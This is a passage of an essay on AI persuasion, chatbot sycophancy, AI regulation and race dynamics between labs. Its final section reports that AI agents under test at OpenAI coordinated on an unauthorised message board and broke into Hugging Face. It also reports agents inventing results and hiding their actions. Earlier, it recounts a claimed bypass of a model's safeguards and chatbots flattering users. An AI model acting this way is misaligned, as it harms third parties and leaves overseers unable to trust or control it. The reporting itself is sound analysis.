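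Models that concentrated on facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that general instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences. Tailoring the message to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, even when the researchers trained models on participants' attitudes, age, gender and party. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

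Many of the claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, fact-checking rated 62 percent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 percent when it used other strategies. The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare on topics they had chosen themselves. AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, and its checkable claims fell from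 about 37 per conversation to about 12.

This fits the aphorism poorly. The participants were open to argument and could not check it fast enough. Their sense that a partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of that partner's claims were wrong. This weakness is serious and may well be old, but it is a limit on attention and knowledge, and calling it an emotion would stretch the word too far. People who face more claims than they can check need time and a reliable fact-checker more than a calmer temperament.

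When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is far from permanent control of people's minds, although the effect might not fade in someone who talks to a persuasive chatbot every day.

### Chatbots and flattery

Flattery is a better case for Wilson. Researchers call chatbots' tendency to agree too much with their users sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases.

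The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers as better and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. The version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), added an experiment in which some participants thought a person had written the reply. They trusted the reply more than those who thought it came from an AI, but the flattery affected both groups' judgment equally.

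However, the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the preference for flattery may just be a dislike of being scolded. They left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three chatbots: one that flattered them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. Afterwards, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the one that challenged them tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

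In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used a flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and their lower satisfaction seems to have come largely from that comparison.

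The parallel with sugar is close. In a small band, approval presumably came from people who knew both sides of a quarrel and had to live with the result, so it was useful information. A flattering chatbot gives the same pleasant feeling without that knowledge, and Cheng and colleagues found that its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. These experiments are the best support for "Paleolithic emotions" in the research on chatbots, but they don't show where the wish for approval comes from. A wish learned at school would produce the same results, and Cheng's participants all lived in the United States.

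Flattery doesn't always make people's decisions worse, either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they hadn't. Those who talked to it also did somewhat better on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

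A more flattering version of the chatbot brought people together less, so the flattery had an effect, but participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that people preferred flattery. The most likely explanation is that the two teams compared different things. Cheng's participants received either approval or condemnation of their own conduct, while Conlon and Schwardmann's received either moderate or heavy flattery. A limit to the appetite for praise also doesn't rule out a mismatch, since people stop enjoying a drink when it gets too sweet. The better decisions are harder to reconcile with the aphorism, because these people got useful advice from a chatbot while it was flattering them.

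## Do old institutions and powerful technology explain the danger from AI?

Few of the institutions that govern AI are medieval. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, American officials control exports under a 2018 law, and DeepMind, the oldest of the leading AI laboratories, dates from 2010. Parliaments and common-law courts have medieval roots, but they have changed a great deal, and an institution's age, like an emotion's, is a poor guide to how well it works. People who apply the aphorism to AI usually seem to mean that institutions are too slow, which is easier to test.

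### Are institutions too slow?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes that four years earlier AI could hardly program, and that it now does most of the programming at the leading AI firms.

The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, assesses credit or helps the police. Most of these duties were to take effect on August 2, 2026. Six days before that, an amendment came into force that postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

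METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how far AI can advance in such a period. An AI system's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes on half its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. If, for illustration, the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would double about 4.4 times in sixteen months, growing about 22-fold. If the best systems could do a day's work at the old deadline, they would be able to do a month's work by the new one.

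That rate is an assumption, and progress may slow down, but the method for measuring such rates seems fairly sound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. If the assumed doubling time of 3.6 months is off by up to 10 percent, the growth would be between 16-fold and 31-fold.

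The same multiple in task length may not always represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The easier range is between about 2 and 30 minutes. The best systems passed it some time ago, so this is less of a problem for forecasts than for the history of the trend.

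A more serious limit is that METR's tasks come from programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, while the duties that the EU postponed concern hiring, credit and policing. A system that can handle programming tasks 22 times as long won't necessarily treat job applicants less fairly. The calculation gives a rough idea of how much AI can change while regulators wait, but it can't measure the harm done by waiting.

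According to the law firm Cobalt, the EU delayed the rules because the technical standards, the systems for checking compliance and the official guidelines were unfinished, so companies would have had to meet requirements that nobody had spelled out. The amendment also banned some further uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office more power to enforce the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against mistaking it for a general pause in regulation. The sixteen-month delay is also short compared with the forty years in Ogburn's best-known example of cultural lag, though the EU may still be too slow for this technology.

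### A fast institution

American officials moved much faster in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. No government had used export controls on access to an AI model before. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, according to AEI, a Washington think tank.

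The two sides disagreed about whether there had been an emergency. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The public could not judge, because the department had acted by confidential letter and without asking for comments.

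The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, but applied it to all foreigners. It was also unclear whether the department could treat a chatbot's reply as an export. Someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, the numbers that make it work, and regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could answer that a foreign laboratory with enough of the model's replies can use them to train a copy. The essay still calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

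Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order stating that it created no licensing requirement for AI models. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to launch the model broadly. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice, even though the framework is called "voluntary". The administration finished that framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

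So slowness is only one way for an institution to fail. The EU was slow partly because many people have to agree on a public standard before companies can follow it, while the Commerce Department was fast because it could send a letter that nobody outside had seen. If the word "medieval" fits either of them, it probably fits the department better, because it gave its orders in secret.

### Is the technology godlike?

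In October 2026 the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that humans have become "godlike as a species". He gave seven reasons, and the science writer Sonia Shah quotes and answers each in *The Divine Human* (2026). Friedman argued that humans have built artificial brains "greater" than their own, connected nearly everyone on the planet, changed the climate, created cyberspace, acquired weapons that could destroy the Earth, and used AI to understand mysteries once reserved for the creator. He also expected them to be able to make anything "from the molecular level up" within a decade or two.

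Shah's strongest arguments are against the claims that humanity's powers are unique. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen about two billion years ago and caused a mass extinction, but people don't consider them divine. A quarter of humanity is not online, and starlings coordinate in huge flocks without a leader. Shah compares the idea that people will make anything from molecules to the idea that they will learn to fly by flapping their arms.

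The rebuttal is weaker on nuclear weapons. Shah replies that a major nuclear war would probably kill only around 30 percent of marine animals and a similar share of land vertebrates, so human destructive power is vast but not planetary. The correction to Friedman is fair, but it gives little reason to worry less. Shah also doubts that hard mathematical problems count as mysteries of the universe. Perhaps they don't, but it still matters that AI has solved some that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for years.

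Much of this dispute is about whether humans deserve the compliment implied by "godlike." Wilson did not mean the word as praise, but it still flatters us, because people usually imagine that a god knows what it is doing and intends the results, whereas nobody intended climate change. Calling technology godlike also gives the whole species credit for it, although a few companies control the most capable AI models and most people have no say in how those companies use them.

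Describing what an AI model can do is more useful than calling it godlike. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. With that information, a government can decide who should have access to such a model, and software companies can hurry to repair the flaws. The word "godlike" would help neither of them, though it does convey that the stakes are high, which is presumably why speakers like it.

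### A race without emotions

The mismatch diagnosis is also a claim about causes, but a simple game shows how a dangerous race can start without old emotions.

Suppose two AI labs must each decide whether to pause or race ahead. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff, and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

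If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Lab A does better by racing in both cases, and so does Lab B, whose payoffs are the same. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest form of a race dynamic, in which each competitor gains by moving faster even though all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

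The argument doesn't depend on fear, greed or tribal loyalty. Two calm people comparing the numbers would race, and so would two computer programs. Tristan Harris's own account of races works the same way.

People inside the labs describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to help develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate one.

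A defender of the aphorism can reply that the payoffs in the table may partly reflect emotions. Some of the value of racing alone, set at 4, is money, but some may be the pleasure of winning or the fear of humiliation by a rival, which are as good candidates for Paleolithic emotions as any. Suppose each lab's leaders cared less about being first, and valued racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. Each lab would then prefer to pause if the other paused (3 against 2.5), but would still race if the other raced (2 against 1). A lab should therefore pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

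At least one company says it has preferences like this. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". If the company is sincere, it needs proof of what its rivals are doing more than it needs better emotions. And if moral emotions are as flexible as Buchanan and Powell think, the payoffs could change again as the labs came to trust each other.

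So emotions can make a race more or less likely, but a regulator can also stop one by fining any lab that races. With the original numbers, a fine of 1.5 cuts the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and the reward for racing together from 2 to 0.5. Pausing is then better whatever the other lab does. Any fine above 1 has this effect, even if the labs' leaders are as competitive as ever.

It can also help if the labs face the same choice repeatedly, because each can then promise to pause for as long as the other does. A lab that breaks the promise gains one point in that round and loses one point in every later round. A lab therefore does best to keep the promise if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But this works only if each lab can see what the other is doing, and it fails if one expects to gain a lead so large that later rounds won't matter.

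This is good support for Wilson's point about medieval institutions, except that the institution needed here is missing rather than old. The race continues because nobody has the authority and the means to check on every competitor and punish those who cheat. Governments can create such an institution within their own borders, but they would have to build an international one together, as they built the postwar bodies that Harris praises.

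### When rivals agree to slow down

Existing law may also make it harder for AI companies to slow down together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging them to do so for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs argue that it violates antitrust law for rivals to agree to improve their products more slowly, because subscribers get less for their money.

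The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down by itself. In the terms of the game, they would let a lab pause alone and get 1, but forbid the two labs from agreeing to pause together and get 3 each. If the courts accept this argument, the law will permit companies to pause only on their own, which is the kind of pause a competitive company is least likely to choose.

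The law can still be sensible, because the table shows only what the labs get. Outsiders can't easily tell companies that agree to hold back a product for safety from companies that do so for profit, and customers need protection from the second kind. The plaintiffs are also far from winning, since they must persuade a court that the leaders' public statements amounted to an agreement at all.

The article in Lawfare argues that companies cooperate less on safety when they are unsure what antitrust law allows, so the suit can matter even if it fails. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said OpenAI need not wait for a waiver. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, because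 they might collude. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. That leaves a lawful way to slow everyone down, with the advantage that officials who answer to voters would set the terms. But it depends on politicians who, for now, do not want to use it. Hawley's worry about corporate power and Trump's dislike of regulation are ordinary political positions, and calling them medieval does not make them easier to answer.

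### Technology that acts by itself

In all of Wilson's versions, the danger comes from what people do with technology. This describes bombs and bulldozers much better than it describes AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted against its intentions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research, a safety organisation whose contractor took part in the investigation, says about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

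METR had already documented similar cases in May, in a report on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report recorded 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes inventing results or trying to hide what they had done. The count shows that the problem is not confined to one company, but not how often agents misbehave, since they also do a great deal of work without incident.

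Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Even wise people who agreed on what they wanted from an AI system, wrote sensible laws and trusted one another completely would still need a method for making the system do what they had agreed on. The aphorism leaves out this problem because it treats technology as a tool with no goals of its own.

One answer is that wise people would not run tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in these experiments, before they knew how to control them. This is partly right, because patient developers would take fewer risks and a good regulator could give them time. But developers learn how a system behaves largely by testing it, and this break-in happened during a test. More time would help only if researchers used it to find methods of control that work.

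The two-lab game assumes, like the aphorism, that whoever wins the race will control what they build. Suppose instead that a lab racing alone might lose control of its system and end up with nothing. If the lab thinks the chance of that is 10 percent, racing alone is still worth 3.6 on average, and it will race. At 40 percent, racing alone is worth only 2.4, and the lab would rather pause if its rival did too. Even if their leaders are equally wise and calm, the two labs may choose differently because they disagree about how hard alignment is.
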